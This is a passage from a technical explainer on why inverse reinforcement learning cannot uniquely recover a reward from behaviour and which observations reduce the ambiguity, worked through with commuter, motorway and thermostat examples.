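The last column of the table lists the natural logarithms of the commuter's choice probabilities, which are 0.332 for the direct route, 0.668 for the café, and 1 for the only route onward from the Café. Used as a reward, these logarithms reproduce the behaviour exactly. They are another shaping of the original reward, with potentials of 3.10 at Home and 3 at the Café.

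This works for any MCE expert. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, took rewards that depend on the state and the action, with a known entropy weight $\alpha$, and proved that the rewards behind a policy $\pi$ are precisely those of the form

$$R(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi(a|s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\, v(s')$$

The function $v$ can assign any number to each state. Whatever the observer picks becomes the expert's value function under the resulting reward.

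Many rewards explain the same policy because a reward contains more independent numbers than the policy does. With $n$ states and $k$ actions in each, a reward consists of $nk$ numbers. The policy has only $n(k-1)$ independent ones, because the probabilities in each state add up to one. That leaves $n$ free numbers, one for each state. In the café example, there are three rewards to find and one probability to observe, and the two free numbers are the potentials of Home and the Café.

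Since $v$ is arbitrary, behaviour gives no direct information about how well off the expert is. For our commuter at the front door, the morning ahead may be worth 3.10 or nothing.

Setting $v$ to zero everywhere gives $R(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi(a|s)$, the log-policy reward. This formula doesn't contain the transition probabilities or the discount factor, so the reward fits the behaviour however patient the observer assumes the expert to be. An expert with this reward would need no foresight, because the immediate reward of each action already explains how often the expert takes it. Cao and colleagues describe such an expert as myopic. For a Boltzmann-rational expert, the observer corrects the formula by subtracting the log-probability of the most common action in each state, so that the best action gets a reward of zero, and then dividing by $\beta$.

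Any policy that gives every action some probability has a log-policy reward that fits it perfectly, even the policy of a commuter who decides by rolling dice or one who has never weighed up the two routes. If the observer accepts any reward, IRL will therefore always find one, and finding it is no evidence that the expert was maximising anything. A good fit is informative only when the observer has restricted the candidates in advance to a family that could have failed to fit. If three weights for minutes, tolls and lateness predict a driver's choices on trips to twenty destinations, the observer has learned something about the driver, because most patterns of driving would not have fitted.

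Algorithms can recover a log-policy reward unintentionally, as the classifier of Fu and colleagues did until they restricted its form. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove more generally that, with either finite or unlimited data, fitting a policy directly by maximum likelihood is equivalent to running entropy-regularised IRL over the corresponding log-policy rewards. IRL with a flexible enough reward may therefore be equivalent to plain imitation.

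In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) deliberately estimate the policy first, using penalised maximum likelihood. They then use a least-squares rule to select a single reward from the set that Cao and colleagues had described. This gives them a definite target, and they prove how quickly an estimate approaches it. They note that the rule picks a representative reward and does not remove the ambiguity. With such a convention, two laboratories can report the same answer from the same data and still not know whether the commuter wants the café.

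### Rewards that depend on luck

Cao and colleagues' formula assigns a reward to a state and an action, so it ignores where the action happens to lead. But people do care about that, as when a driver who takes the motorway cares whether it turns out to be jammed.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, let the reward depend on the next state as well, and found a further ambiguity that they call S′-redistribution, after the usual symbol for that state. Two rewards differ by S′-redistribution if, for every state and action, they agree on average over the possible next states:

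$$E_{S' \sim p(\cdot|s,a)}\big[R_1(s,a,S')\big] = E_{S' \sim p(\cdot|s,a)}\big[R_2(s,a,S')\big]$$

Jams occur on the motorway one day in five, so a reward of −20 for a clear run and −50 for a jam averages −26. A reward of −31 for a clear run and −6 for a jam has the same average, but it would fit someone who likes jams. The motorist has to choose before knowing whether there will be a jam, so only the average affects the choice, and the record of choices cannot show whether this person likes or hates jams.

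The lateness penalty has the same problem. A penalty of 25 minutes on the one morning in five when the motorway is jammed has the same effect on choices as a flat dislike of the motorway worth 5 minutes on every trip. S′-redistribution also permits any reward for impossible steps, such as setting off down the motorway and ending up on the river road.

Potential shaping moves reward between the steps of a trajectory, whereas S′-redistribution moves it between the possible outcomes of a single step. Skalse and colleagues prove that even knowing the exact value $Q^*(s,a)$ of every action in every state determines the reward only up to S′-redistribution.

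### What each kind of expert reveals

By their main theorem about noisy experts, a Boltzmann-rational policy with a known $\beta$ determines the reward up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution, and an MCE policy with a known entropy weight leaves exactly the same ambiguity. That is, two rewards produce the same policy if and only if some combination of these changes turns one into the other. Everything about the reward that these changes don't affect can therefore be learned from enough data, including the size of the café route's lead.

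An optimal expert reveals less. Suppose the walker now takes the café route every single morning. The observer learns that the café route is better, but a lead of 0.7 and a lead of 700 would produce the same record. Skalse and colleagues call the permitted changes optimality-preserving transformations. A new reward $R_2$ has the same optimal actions as $R_1$ if there is some function $\psi$ of the state for which

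$$E_{S' \sim p(\cdot|s,a)}\big[R_2(s,a,S') + \gamma\,\psi(S')\big] \le \psi(s)$$

for every state and action, with equality exactly when the action is optimal under $R_1$. The condition amounts to a recipe. Invent a value $\psi(s)$ for each state. Set the rewards of the optimal actions so that they deliver those values on average, and give every other action any reward that makes it fall short. With $\psi$ at 2.7 for Home and 3 for the Café, the recipe returns the café route's original rewards of 0 and 3, but the direct route may have any reward below 2.7, whether that is 2 or −1,000.

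By the theorem, an optimal policy determines the reward up to these transformations, provided that the expert takes every optimal action at least some of the time. This condition matters because an expert who is indifferent between two routes may always take the same one out of habit, and the observer then cannot tell the tie from a clear preference. If such unseen ties are possible, the observer again cannot rule out the constant reward, under which all actions are tied.

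Skalse later compared what the models reveal about the ranking of whole policies. Potential shaping and S′-redistribution never change that ranking in the original environment, so a Boltzmann-rational or MCE expert reveals it completely. An optimal expert reveals it in general only in the trivial case of one state and two actions. If the walker could also take a tram but still always went by the café, the record would not show whether the tram or the direct walk ranked second. If they sometimes took the other two routes, the frequency of each would show which they preferred.

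An expert who makes mistakes can reveal more than one who never does, because the models link how often a mistake occurs to how much reward it loses. Noise without this link doesn't help. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes this point about an expert who usually takes the best action but sometimes picks one at random. This policy reveals the best action but not how much worse the others are. The identifiability results extend to smooth forms of randomness other than entropy, but the recovered reward depends on which form the observer assumes. The extra information in a noisy record therefore comes partly from the assumption about the noise, and is only as reliable as that assumption.

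### States the expert never visits

A policy says what the expert would do in every state. Trajectories only show what the expert did in the states that came up.

In theory, this makes little difference with a Boltzmann-rational or MCE expert. Such experts take every action occasionally, so unlimited trajectories reveal the policy in every reachable state. Skalse and colleagues prove that the only added ambiguity is in the reward for steps that cannot be reached from the start. In practice, some actions may be very rare. At $\beta = 1$, the expert would take a route that is worse by 10 units about once in 22,000 mornings, or once in 88 years of commuting at 250 working days a year.

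An optimal expert leaves whole parts of the environment unvisited. Suppose the walker could also go from Home to a Park, and there either feed the ducks or read the paper, but always goes by the café. The record doesn't show which they would prefer in the park. The rewards there are almost unconstrained, except that they must not make the park worth the detour. If feeding the ducks earns 100 and ends the trip, then at a discount factor of 0.9 it adds 90 to the value of going to the park. The walker's choice is then optimal only if the step from Home to the Park has a reward below −87.3. So the reward can describe a person who loves feeding the ducks, as long as it also gives them a strong enough dislike of going to the park.

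### A thermostat with two weights

Control engineers usually restrict the cost function to a particular form, which rules out many of the alternatives that would explain the same behaviour. Suppose a thermostat measures the deviation $x$ of a room from its target temperature and responds with an amount of heating or cooling $u$. The next deviation is $ax + bu$, where $a$ and $b$ are known properties of the room. The cost of each step is $qx^2 + ru^2$, where $q$ is the weight on discomfort and $r$ the weight on energy. For positive weights, the best controller is $u = -kx$, where $k$ is a constant. How much can we learn about $q$ and $r$ from $k$?

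Doubling both weights doubles the cost of every course of action and leaves the best one unchanged, so $k$ can reveal their ratio at most. To see that it does reveal the ratio, write the lowest achievable future cost as $px^2$. Bellman's equation, without discounting, is then

$$px^2 = \min_u \big[qx^2 + ru^2 + p(ax+bu)^2\big]$$

Let $m = a - bk$ be the share of a deviation that remains after one step. At the minimum the derivative with respect to $u$ is zero, which gives $p = rk/(bm)$. Putting this back into the equation and solving for the ratio gives

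$$\frac{q}{r} = \frac{k(1 - am)}{bm}$$

If $a = b = 1$ and the thermostat corrects half of any deviation at each step, then $k$ and $m$ are both 0.5 and the ratio is 0.5. The weights might be 1 and 2, or 50 and 100.

Both the commuter and this controller are optimal, but the commuter's choice revealed only which route was better, whereas the controller's behaviour reveals an exact rate of exchange between comfort and energy. This is because heating varies continuously, so the controller stops where the benefit of a little more comfort would equal the penalty for the extra energy. Choosing between two roads doesn't require the commuter to find a point where the benefit and penalty are equal.

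Unlike the log-policy reward, the restricted form can't explain some behaviour. In this room, a thermostat with $k$ above 1 overshoots the target every time. The formula then gives a negative ratio, so no pair of positive weights can explain its behaviour. This is a simple example of Kalman's finding that some controllers are not optimal for any cost of the permitted kind.

Even the ratio depends on choices that the engineer made beforehand. If future costs are discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step, the same thermostat implies a ratio of 0.61 instead of 0.5. The ratio also depends on the form of the cost. With weights of 1 and 2 and no discounting, shaping the cost by adding the change in $x^2$ from each step to the next gives $x^2 + 3u^2 + 2xu$, because the next deviation is $x + u$. The best controller still corrects half of each deviation, but the weights on $x^2$ and $u^2$ are now 1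 and 3. The formula gave a single ratio only because the original form has no $xu$ term, and the engineer cannot tell from recordings of the thermostat whether leaving that term out was right.

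## When does the ambiguity do harm, and which observations reduce it?

Ambiguity does no harm if every reward that fits the data leads to the same decision. Skalse and colleagues express this condition by treating both the data and the decision as things one could compute from the reward. Let $f(R)$ be the data that an expert with reward $R$ would produce, and let $g(R)$ be whatever the user needs, such as the best route to work. The data are sufficient if, for every pair of rewards,

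$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \implies g(R_1) = g(R_2)$$

The ambiguity tolerance of a use is how uncertain we can be about the reward without changing the result. Because this tolerance varies between uses, the same demonstrations can be ample for one use and useless for another.

### Acting in the same environment

Much of the ambiguity in a recovered reward is harmless when the reward is used only to choose the best action in the environment where the expert was observed. In the café example, the original reward gives 2 for walking straight to work, 0 for walking to the café and 3 for walking on from there. The shaped reward gives 2, 2.7 and 0 for the same steps. A robot maximizing either reward goes by the café.

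An optimal expert's trajectories contain less information about the reward than almost any other kind of data, but they are enough to compute an optimal policy in that environment. Most richer data are therefore enough too. Skalse and colleagues note an exception, which is an error-free ranking of outcomes. Suppose the driver from the earlier example ranks a clear motorway above the river road, and the river road above a jam. The ranking is the same whether the trip takes 50 minutes in a jam or 500, but the better route depends on which it is. At 50, the motorway averages 26 minutes and beats the river road's 30. At 500, the motorway averages 116, and the river road is far better.

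If an optimal expert always uses one of two equally good routes, the learned reward may make the other look worse. Skalse and colleagues consider this a mild failure, because a machine that copies the habit still takes an equally good route. The ambiguity is more worrying when the planner is imperfect. A reward that fits an optimal expert can rank all the inferior routes wrongly, so a machine that fails to find the best route may choose a terrible one.

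### What happens when the road closes

Now suppose builders close the road from the Café to Work, so that a trip to the Café ends there. Going direct earns 2 under both rewards, but going to the Café earns 0 under the original reward and 2.7 under the shaped one. The better choice is therefore to go direct under the original reward and to go to the Café under the shaped one.

The shaped reward adds a bonus when the commuter travels to the Café and subtracts it when the commuter continues to work. When the road closes, the bonus is never subtracted.

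Skalse and colleagues prove a more drastic result for rewards that may depend on the next state. It concerns two environments that have the same states and actions, but where some actions have different outcome probabilities. Whatever average rewards we pick for those actions in the second environment, some reward function produces them there and still fits the expert's behaviour in the first environment perfectly.

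The motorway shows why. Let $c$ be the reward for a clear run and $j$ the reward for a jam. With jams one day in five, the driver's choices reveal at most the average, $0.8c + 0.2j = -26$. Suppose roadworks raise the frequency of jams to three days in ten, and someone wants the motorway's new average to be $L$. They need

$$0.7c + 0.3j = L$$

These two equations in two unknowns have a solution for every $L$. Rewards of −58 for a clear run and 102 for a jam fit the old record and give a new average of −10. Rewards of 122 and −618 fit it equally well and give −100. With the true rewards, −20 and −50, the average is −29, slightly better than the river road's −30.

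The theorem assumes that rewards can be any size. Subtracting one equation from the other gives $L = -26 + 0.1(j - c)$. If the observer knows that a jam is worse than a clear run, but by no more than 100 minutes, then the new average $L$ lies between −36 and −26. The observer still can't tell which road is better, but this limits the error to ten minutes. Small changes in an environment are dangerous mainly when the observer doesn't know which rewards are sensible.

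The theorem also assumes that the reward can depend on the next state. If it may depend only on the current state and the action, taking the motorway earns −26 whether the road is clear or jammed, so no reward can be redistributed between the two outcomes. If this restriction is false, the learned reward can favour the wrong route. With jams on two days in five, the driver's true average on the motorway falls to −32 and the river road becomes the better choice, but the restricted reward stays at −26 and still favours the motorway. The restriction also does not guarantee that a learned reward will transfer to another environment. The café example involved no chance, and transfer still failed.

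### Predictions that survive

Cao and colleagues cite the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change when policy changes, so past behaviour is a poor guide to behaviour under a new policy. But some predictions require knowing only part of the reward.

Suppose an employer offers the commuter who walks past the café a bonus worth 0.5 for coming straight to work. The café route's lead falls from 0.7 to 0.2 under the original reward and every shaped version of it, because the bonus adds the same amount to each candidate reward and doesn't change the environment. The analyst can therefore predict that the commuter will still take the café route, as long as the analyst knows how much the bonus is worth to the commuter. The same reasoning applies to many changes in taxes and prices, but not to a road closure, which changes the environment.

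*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Rolland and colleagues, gives an exact test for whether rewards inferred from experts will carry over to a new environment. It assumes maximum causal entropy (MCE) experts. Every reward that fits the observed experts leads to optimal behaviour in the new environment if and only if watching another expert there would reveal nothing more about the reward. The test compares the ranks of two matrices, that is, the number of independent equations in each. The matrices consist only of transition probabilities and discount factors, so an analyst can run the test before observing any behaviour.

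One of their examples is a simulated firm that decides how much to invest, given its capital and a level of productivity that it cannot influence. They used data from two such firms, with productivity shocks of size 0.02 and 0.04. These data didn't identify the reward, because that required a matrix of rank 799 and the actual rank was 552. But they passed the test for a third firm with shocks of 0.6, so any reward that fits the first two firms would predict the third firm's investment correctly.

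The reward stays ambiguous here because nothing the firm does affects its productivity. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts can identify the reward in any environment that contains a variable the experts cannot affect. For example, a commuter may love sunny mornings, but this preference does not affect which road they take, so an observer cannot learn it from their choices. Not knowing it is harmless as long as the commuter cannot control the weather.

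### Watching on a different day

The closed road causes the transfer failure but can also be used to fix it. The table shows how a Boltzmann-rational commuter with $\beta = 1$ would behave under each reward.

| Situation | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary morning | Café on 67% of mornings | Café on 67% |
| Bonus of 0.5 for going direct | Café on 55% | Café on 55% |
| Road from Café to Work closed | Café on 12% | Café on 67% |
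| Discount factor of 0.5 instead of 0.9 | Café on 38% | Café on 67% |

The reward is $x$ for walking from Home to Work, $y$ for Home to Café and $z$ for Café to Work. On ordinary mornings, the log-odds of going to the Café are $y + 0.9z - x = 0.7$. If the commuter goes to the Café on 12 per cent of the days when the road is closed, the log-odds on those days are −2, so $y - x = -2$. Subtracting this from the first equation gives $0.9z = 2.7$, so $z = 3$, which rules out the shaped reward.

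We still know only the difference between the other two rewards. Walking direct earns 2 more than walking to the Café, but the values could be 2 and 0 or 102 and 100. Observing more days with the road closed would not narrow this down, because the commuter always has to leave Home by one of these two steps.

An action with a known reward would resolve the ambiguity. Suppose the commuter can also stay at home, and the observer knows that this earns 0. With the road open and $x = 2$, a commuter with the original reward stays at home on about 4 per cent of mornings and walks direct 7.4 times as often as that. The natural logarithm of 7.4 is 2, which recovers $x$. If staying at home is actually worth 1, the observer's estimates of $x$ and $y$ are both too low by 1. This error doesn't affect the choice of route, but it matters to anyone deciding whether the trip is worth making.

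The closed-road calculation assumes that only the road has changed. If the builders' noise also makes a trip to the Café less pleasant by 1, the commuter goes there less often, and the observer infers that $z$ is 4.1 instead of 3.

### How different must the environments be?

Cao and colleagues generalise the calculation to two MCE experts with the same reward. Each expert's policy determines the reward except for a free value $v(s)$ in every state. Since the reward is the same, the two formulas must agree for every state and action:

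$$\alpha\log\pi_1(a|s) + v_1(s) - \gamma_1\sum_{s'}p_1(s'|s,a)\,v_1(s') = \alpha\log\pi_2(a|s) + v_2(s) - \gamma_2\sum_{s'}p_2(s'|s,a)\,v_2(s')$$

With $n$ states and $k$ actions, this makes $nk$ equations for $2n$ unknown values. If the environments or the discount factors differ enough, the equations determine the reward up to one constant added everywhere. Rolland and colleagues restate this condition as another rank test, in which the coefficient matrix must have rank $2n - 1$. This is the highest possible rank, because the constant cannot be inferred from any behaviour.

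A change in the environment can also be useless. If the builders close the direct road instead, the commuter has to go past the café, so we learn nothing about the commuter's preferences.

There may also be no reward that fits both policies. This is valuable because one can always find a reward that fits a single policy, so a second environment makes it possible to test the assumptions.

Observing two discount factors can identify $z$, just as observing two environments can. Suppose a second commuter has the same reward but a discount factor of 0.5, and takes the café route on 38 per cent of mornings. The café's lead is then −0.5 instead of 0.7. The difference between the leads, 1.2, must equal $(0.9 - 0.5)z$, so $z$ is again 3. This estimate assumes that both commuters have exactly the same reward. If the second commuter's reward for the Café is actually 0.5 lower, the lead is −1.0 and the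 estimate of $z$ rises to 4.25.

Comparing experts in very similar situations identifies the reward in theory but hardly in practice. With discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, the leads differ by only $0.01z$, so an error of 0.01 in one measured lead shifts the estimate of $z$ by 1. Measuring a lead that precisely would take about 45,000 mornings, or 180 years of commuting. Cao and colleagues warn about this instability. Rolland and colleagues note that small errors in the estimated transition probabilities can make the rank test misleading, so they give a stricter version with a safety margin.

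Another option is to restrict the reward to a weighted sum of known features. In the investment example, Rolland and colleagues allowed only the firm's sales, the capital left after depreciation and the amount invested. Observing two firms was then enough to identify the reward exactly, including the constant. But a hand-written list of features can omit something the expert values. If managers also enjoy running a large company and no separate feature captures this, the method will attribute the enjoyment to the financial value of capital.

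### Running experiments on the expert

An observer who can set the tasks learns much faster. Suppose the commuter is optimal and always takes the café route, so that its reward could exceed the direct route's by 0.7 or by 700. The observer offers a payment for taking the direct route. The commuter switches for a payment of 1, doesn't switch for 0.5, and switches for 0.75. Further offers narrow the range around 0.7.

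Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a general procedure for rewards that depend only on the state. In every state, the expert can either stay put or move to a reference state whose reward is 0 by convention, and the experimenter adds known rewards that differ from task to task. Each demonstration gives a yes-or-no answer about every state's reward at once, so the number of demonstrations needed doesn't grow with the number of states. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, ten demonstrations are enough to determine every state's reward to within a thousandth.

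The procedure assumes an optimal expert whose underlying reward never changes. If the commuter absent-mindedly takes the café route despite an offer of 1, the search permanently rules out a lead of 1 or less.

An assistant usually can't choose its tasks, so Amin and colleagues designed one that learns from whatever tasks it is given and receives a demonstration whenever it surprises the human. It keeps a region of candidate rewards and acts on the one at the centre. Each demonstration rules out about half of the region. The number of mistakes the assistant can make is at most of order $d^2\log(d/\varepsilon)$, where $d$ is the number of states or features and $\varepsilon$ is the largest loss that the human overlooks. It may never identify the reward, because if the same task keeps coming up, it can copy the first demonstration forever. It has to distinguish between rewards only when the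 difference affects its decisions.

Experiments matter even more if the expert responds to the observer. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies a leader who commits to a policy and a follower who then responds to it, such as rangers and a poacher. Suppose the rangers patrol the north of a park half the time. A poacher who gains 4 there when the rangers are away and 0 when they are present earns 2 on average. So does a poacher who gains 2 there regardless of the rangers. Both behave identically while the patrols stay the same. If the rangers move to the north permanently, the first poacher has no reason to go there, but the second carries on as before.

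Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, no amount of data from one fixed policy lets the leader guarantee, with better than even odds, that its loss will be below a certain level, whatever method it uses. They propose that the leader instead change its policy each round, choosing the one whose response should be most informative. The loss then falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$ after $K$ rounds, so quadrupling the number of rounds halves it. They also prove that no method can do substantially better. In a simulated anti-poaching task, their method roughly matched or beat every alternative they tried.

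These results cover games in which each side makes a single choice per round, and they assume that the features and the follower's level of noise are known. They also assume that the follower responds to each policy without trying to influence later ones. A real poacher who realised that the patrols were experiments could avoid the best sites for a while, leading the rangers to infer a false reward.

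### Asking for comparisons

An observer can show the expert two trajectories and ask which is better, instead of watching the expert act. The usual model is again Boltzmann-rational, so the expert prefers the trajectory with the higher total reward more often when the difference is larger.

Skalse and colleagues show that it matters a great deal which trajectories the observer compares. If they are complete trips from Home, the café walker's answers only reveal the lead of 0.7 once more. If the observer can also ask about fragments, including a single step against nothing at all, the answers determine the reward of every possible step exactly. When the expert prefers a step to nothing with probability $p$, its reward is

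$$R(s,a,s') = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

At $\beta = 1$, a commuter with the original reward would prefer the walk from the Café to Work over nothing 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent under the shaped reward.

This precision comes from the assumed noise. The choices of an expert who never made mistakes would show only that the walk is better than nothing, and Skalse and colleagues stress that under many other kinds of noise, choices would not show how much better either. The method also needs people to judge a step in isolation, which may be hard. Someone asked about walking to the Café may also think of the pleasant walk on to work, and answer as if the step were worth 2.7 instead of 0. The observer would then count the onward walk twice.

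Skalse and colleagues also prove that combining two kinds of data reduces the ambiguity whenever each rules out reward functions that the other allows. Within a single environment, however, most kinds of data tend to leave the same ambiguities. Skalse and colleagues suggest that data from several environments are more promising.

### When no more data are available

Often the observer has one set of demonstrations and cannot get more. The observer must then use some principle to choose among the rewards that fit them. Two papers from 2025 do this in quite different ways.

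Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, average the rewards that fit the demonstrations. They consider it too optimistic to pick any fitting reward and too cautious to prepare for the worst one. Averaging requires a prior, and they show that the obvious one, which weights every reward between −1 and 1 equally, is biased because it makes some policies more likely than others before any data arrive. They construct priors without this bias and derive simple formulas for the average reward, which they call the centroid.

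For an MCE expert, the centroid is the log-policy reward, up to a change of scale. For an optimal expert, it is 1 for each action the expert took and 0 for the alternatives in the same states. In the café example, the centroid therefore favours going to the Café even when the road beyond it is closed. In simulations where the expert moved around a grid, the learner still mostly repeated the expert's actions when the new environment reversed the direction of every arrow action. Averaging over all the reward functions that fit the demonstrations comes close to copying the expert. This is defensible if one knows nothing about the reward, but a poor choice if one knows that people go to places for a reason.

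*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) instead looks for the simplest reward that fits the demonstrations. The reward can change during a task, as when someone exploring a town becomes thirsty and later wants to go home. One version of the method finds the reward with the fewest changes. It works backwards from the end of the task, extending each period for as long as a single reward can explain it. Another version looks for a reward built from as few features as possible, without needing those features to be specified in advance.

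A method that favors simple explanations needs a lot of data. In a grid of 25 cells with five true changes of reward, the method found all five from 8 million trajectories, but only about one from 200,000. When data are scarce, it reports too few changes, and a user could easily mistake this for evidence that the expert's goals were stable.

Shehab and colleagues also tested transfer to two altered grids, one with barriers and one with cells that were hard to leave. The reward built from few features predicted the expert's behaviour almost as well as the true reward did, and better than the rewards from two older methods. But the simulated expert's true reward was a mixture of only two features, and the method received the expert's exact policy instead of a sample of trajectories. The test shows that a recovered reward can transfer when the true reward is as simple as the method assumes.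 Real preferences may have many small components, in which case the simplest reward that fits the behaviour will leave some out.

### Checking a learned reward

Comparing two rewards number by number is misleading, since the original and shaped rewards in the café example have different numbers but favor the same behavior on every ordinary morning. *STARC* (2023) provides a family of distance measures that ignore such differences. Each measure first converts both rewards to a standard form, which removes potential shaping and any redistribution between the possible outcomes of a step. It then divides each converted reward by its size, which removes the units, and measures the distance between the two results.

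One way to get a standard form is to take a fixed policy, such as choosing at random, and calculate how much better or worse each action is than following that policy. In the café example, a commuter who tosses a coin at Home gets an average reward of 2.35. Under both rewards, going direct is 0.35 worse than this average and going by the café is 0.35 better, so the distance between the two rewards is zero. With the road closed, the standard forms are 1 and −1 for the original reward, but −0.35 and 0.35 for the shaped one. Once each is divided by its size, they are opposites, which is the largest distance possible.

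A small distance between two rewards guarantees that optimising one will not score badly on the other, but only in the environment used for the calculation, so the distance should also be measured in any other environment where the reward will be used. Calculating it requires knowing both rewards, so it works best in simulations, where researchers know the true one. With real people, researchers can use it to check whether the rewards learned by two methods, or from two halves of the data, agree, although both could be wrong in the same way.

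A direct alternative is to test the machine's decisions. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, compare this to a driving test, which should be short and work for any candidate. They call a policy $\varepsilon$-value aligned if, from every state, its total reward under the human's reward function is within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable, so the machine's own reward function need not match the human's.

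Exact alignment ($\varepsilon = 0$) can be proved from a set of inequalities on the machine's weights, assuming the machine is optimal for some weighted sum of features and the human uses the same features. Each inequality requires the machine's weights to rank an action that is best for the human above an inferior one. For a driver who prefers the reliable river road to the motorway, one inequality is enough: the machine must treat a late arrival as worse than losing 20 minutes. The tester can read the weights directly, or work from the machine's stated rewards, its values or its preferences between trajectories. Watching its actions cannot prove exact alignment, because a machine that took the river road in every test might still take the motorway occasionally.

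A machine that counts a late arrival as equal to 21 minutes of travel and one that counts it as equal to 500 both pass the test. If the river road closes and the only alternative to the motorway is a 60-minute detour that is never late, the first machine will take the motorway and the second will take the detour. Passing therefore verifies alignment only in the test environment. But Brown and colleagues also show that a tester who can design the test environments needs only two to verify alignment across an infinite family of environments. Verification takes fewer questions than learning the reward because the tester already knows the right answers.

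That last condition is hard to meet, since people turn to demonstrations when they can't write their reward down. Brown and colleagues suggest inferring the tester's reward from the tester's preferences, then generating the test from it. Any error in the inferred reward carries over into the test, and a machine that shares the error will pass.

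## What happens when the expert does not choose as the method assumes?

Every result so far assumes that the observer has the right behavioural model. Misspecification is a mismatch between the assumed model and how the expert really chooses. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite work showing that human data differ observably from data generated by the three standard models.

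Let $f$ be the model that the observer assumes, and let $g$ be the way the expert actually turns a reward into behaviour. An expert with the reward $R^*$ produces the behaviour $g(R^*)$, and the observer looks for a reward $R_H$ that would explain it:

$$f(R_H) = g(R^*)$$

If the expert doesn't choose the way the method assumes, the inferred reward can be wrong even with unlimited data. The wrong reward fits the behaviour perfectly, so the observer can't detect the error from the fit.

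Skalse and Abate call $f$ robust to $g$ if every $R_H$ that solves this equation is equivalent to $R^*$. They use two standards of equivalence. The weaker requires the two rewards to have the same optimal policies in the observed environment, and the stronger requires them to rank all policies in the same order. They also require $f$ to meet the standard when $f$ is correct, and to be able to explain any behaviour the expert might produce.

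### Which errors each model tolerates

| Assumed model | Still finds the right optimal policies if | Still ranks all policies correctly if |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | The model is exactly right | Never, even if the model is right |
| Boltzmann-rational | The expert takes every action sometimes, and the best ones most often | Only $\beta$ is wrong |
| Maximum causal entropy (MCE) | The error is one of a set with no simple description | Only the entropy weight is wrong |

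The optimal model tolerates no misspecification because it treats the expert's actions as the list of best actions, so any departure from optimal choice changes the list. Even the entry in the table holds only if, in the model, the expert takes every optimal action at least some of the time.

The Boltzmann-rational model tolerates much more deviation from its assumptions. Suppose the café walker takes the better route on 90 per cent of mornings, whatever the size of its lead. An observer who assumes $\beta = 1$ infers a lead of 2.2 instead of the true 0.7, but still ranks the café route first. The error matters if an employer offers a bonus worth 1 for coming straight to work. The observer would predict that the walker will usually turn it down, but the walker will usually take it.

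With three routes, the observer can also get the ranking wrong. Suppose the walker can also take a tram, and takes the tram and the direct walk by mistake equally often. The observer then concludes that those two routes are equally good, even if the walker prefers one of them. Assuming the wrong $\beta$ does not change the ranking if it is wrong by the same factor everywhere, because that only rescales the reward. But no single $\beta$ fits a walker who chooses carefully at home and carelessly at later junctions.

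Skalse and Abate place the MCE model between the other two. An MCE expert can take the best action less often than a worse one, which misleads an observer who assumes the Boltzmann model. Suppose the driver with two northern roads and one southern road needs 30 minutes for each northern trip and 29 minutes for the southern one. With an entropy weight of 10 minutes, an MCE driver crosses by the north bridge on 64 per cent of trips, because there are two ways to continue from it. A Boltzmann observer with $\beta = 0.1$ infers that the north bridge is better by about 6 minutes, although it is worse by one.

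### Wrong discount factors and wrong dynamics

None of the three models meets even the weaker standard if the observer has the wrong discount factor or transition probabilities. They fail because they leave the reward function ambiguous. Potential shaping moves reward between steps without affecting behaviour, but these changes cancel out only at one particular discount factor.

Suppose the café walker has a discount factor of 0.9 and the observer assumes 0.89. Let $z$ be the inferred reward for walking from the Café to Work. The observer accepts any $z$, as long as the other rewards adjust so that the café route leads by 0.7 at a discount factor of 0.89. At the walker's real discount factor, the same reward gives the café route a lead of

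$$0.7 + (0.90 - 0.89)\,z$$

If $z$ is −100, the lead is −0.3. The inferred reward fits the record perfectly but makes the direct route better for this walker.

Wrong transition probabilities cause the same problem through S′-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of one step. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of an agent on a grid that may be slippery. On the slippery grid, a step to the right lands straight to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, with equal probability. One reward might give 1 for each landing, while another might give −1 for landing straight to the right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so both favour stepping right on the slippery grid. If the grid is not slippery, a step to the right always lands straight to the right, so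 the second reward penalises it.

Now suppose the grid is not slippery, and the agent keeps stepping right because it gains by doing so. An observer who wrongly believes that the grid is slippery can explain this with either reward. If the observer picks the second, a machine that pursues it on the real grid will avoid going right.

### How large the error can be

In their 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct reward, but did not settle the question. Their 2024 paper shows that it does not guarantee one. They measure the error with one of the STARC distances, which is 0 if two rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in the opposite order. Almost all pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart.

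In any environment where actions ever affect what happens next, no standard model can guarantee a distance below 0.5 if the assumed discount factor differs at all from the real one. Any error in the transition probabilities, even those of a single action, has the same consequence. The guarantee is then no better than what one would expect from a reward picked at random.

A third theorem concerns small changes in the observed behaviour, whatever causes them. For example, two café walkers might both get a reward of 2 for walking straight to work and 0 for walking to the café, but one gets 2.23 for the onward walk and the other gets 2.21. With $\beta = 1$, the first goes by the café on 50.2 per cent of mornings and the second on 49.7 per cent. Their records are almost identical, yet they rank the two routes in opposite orders, so the distance between their rewards is 1. Skalse and Abate prove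 that such pairs exist, with behaviour as similar as one likes, for every model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward, including the Boltzmann-rational and MCE models.

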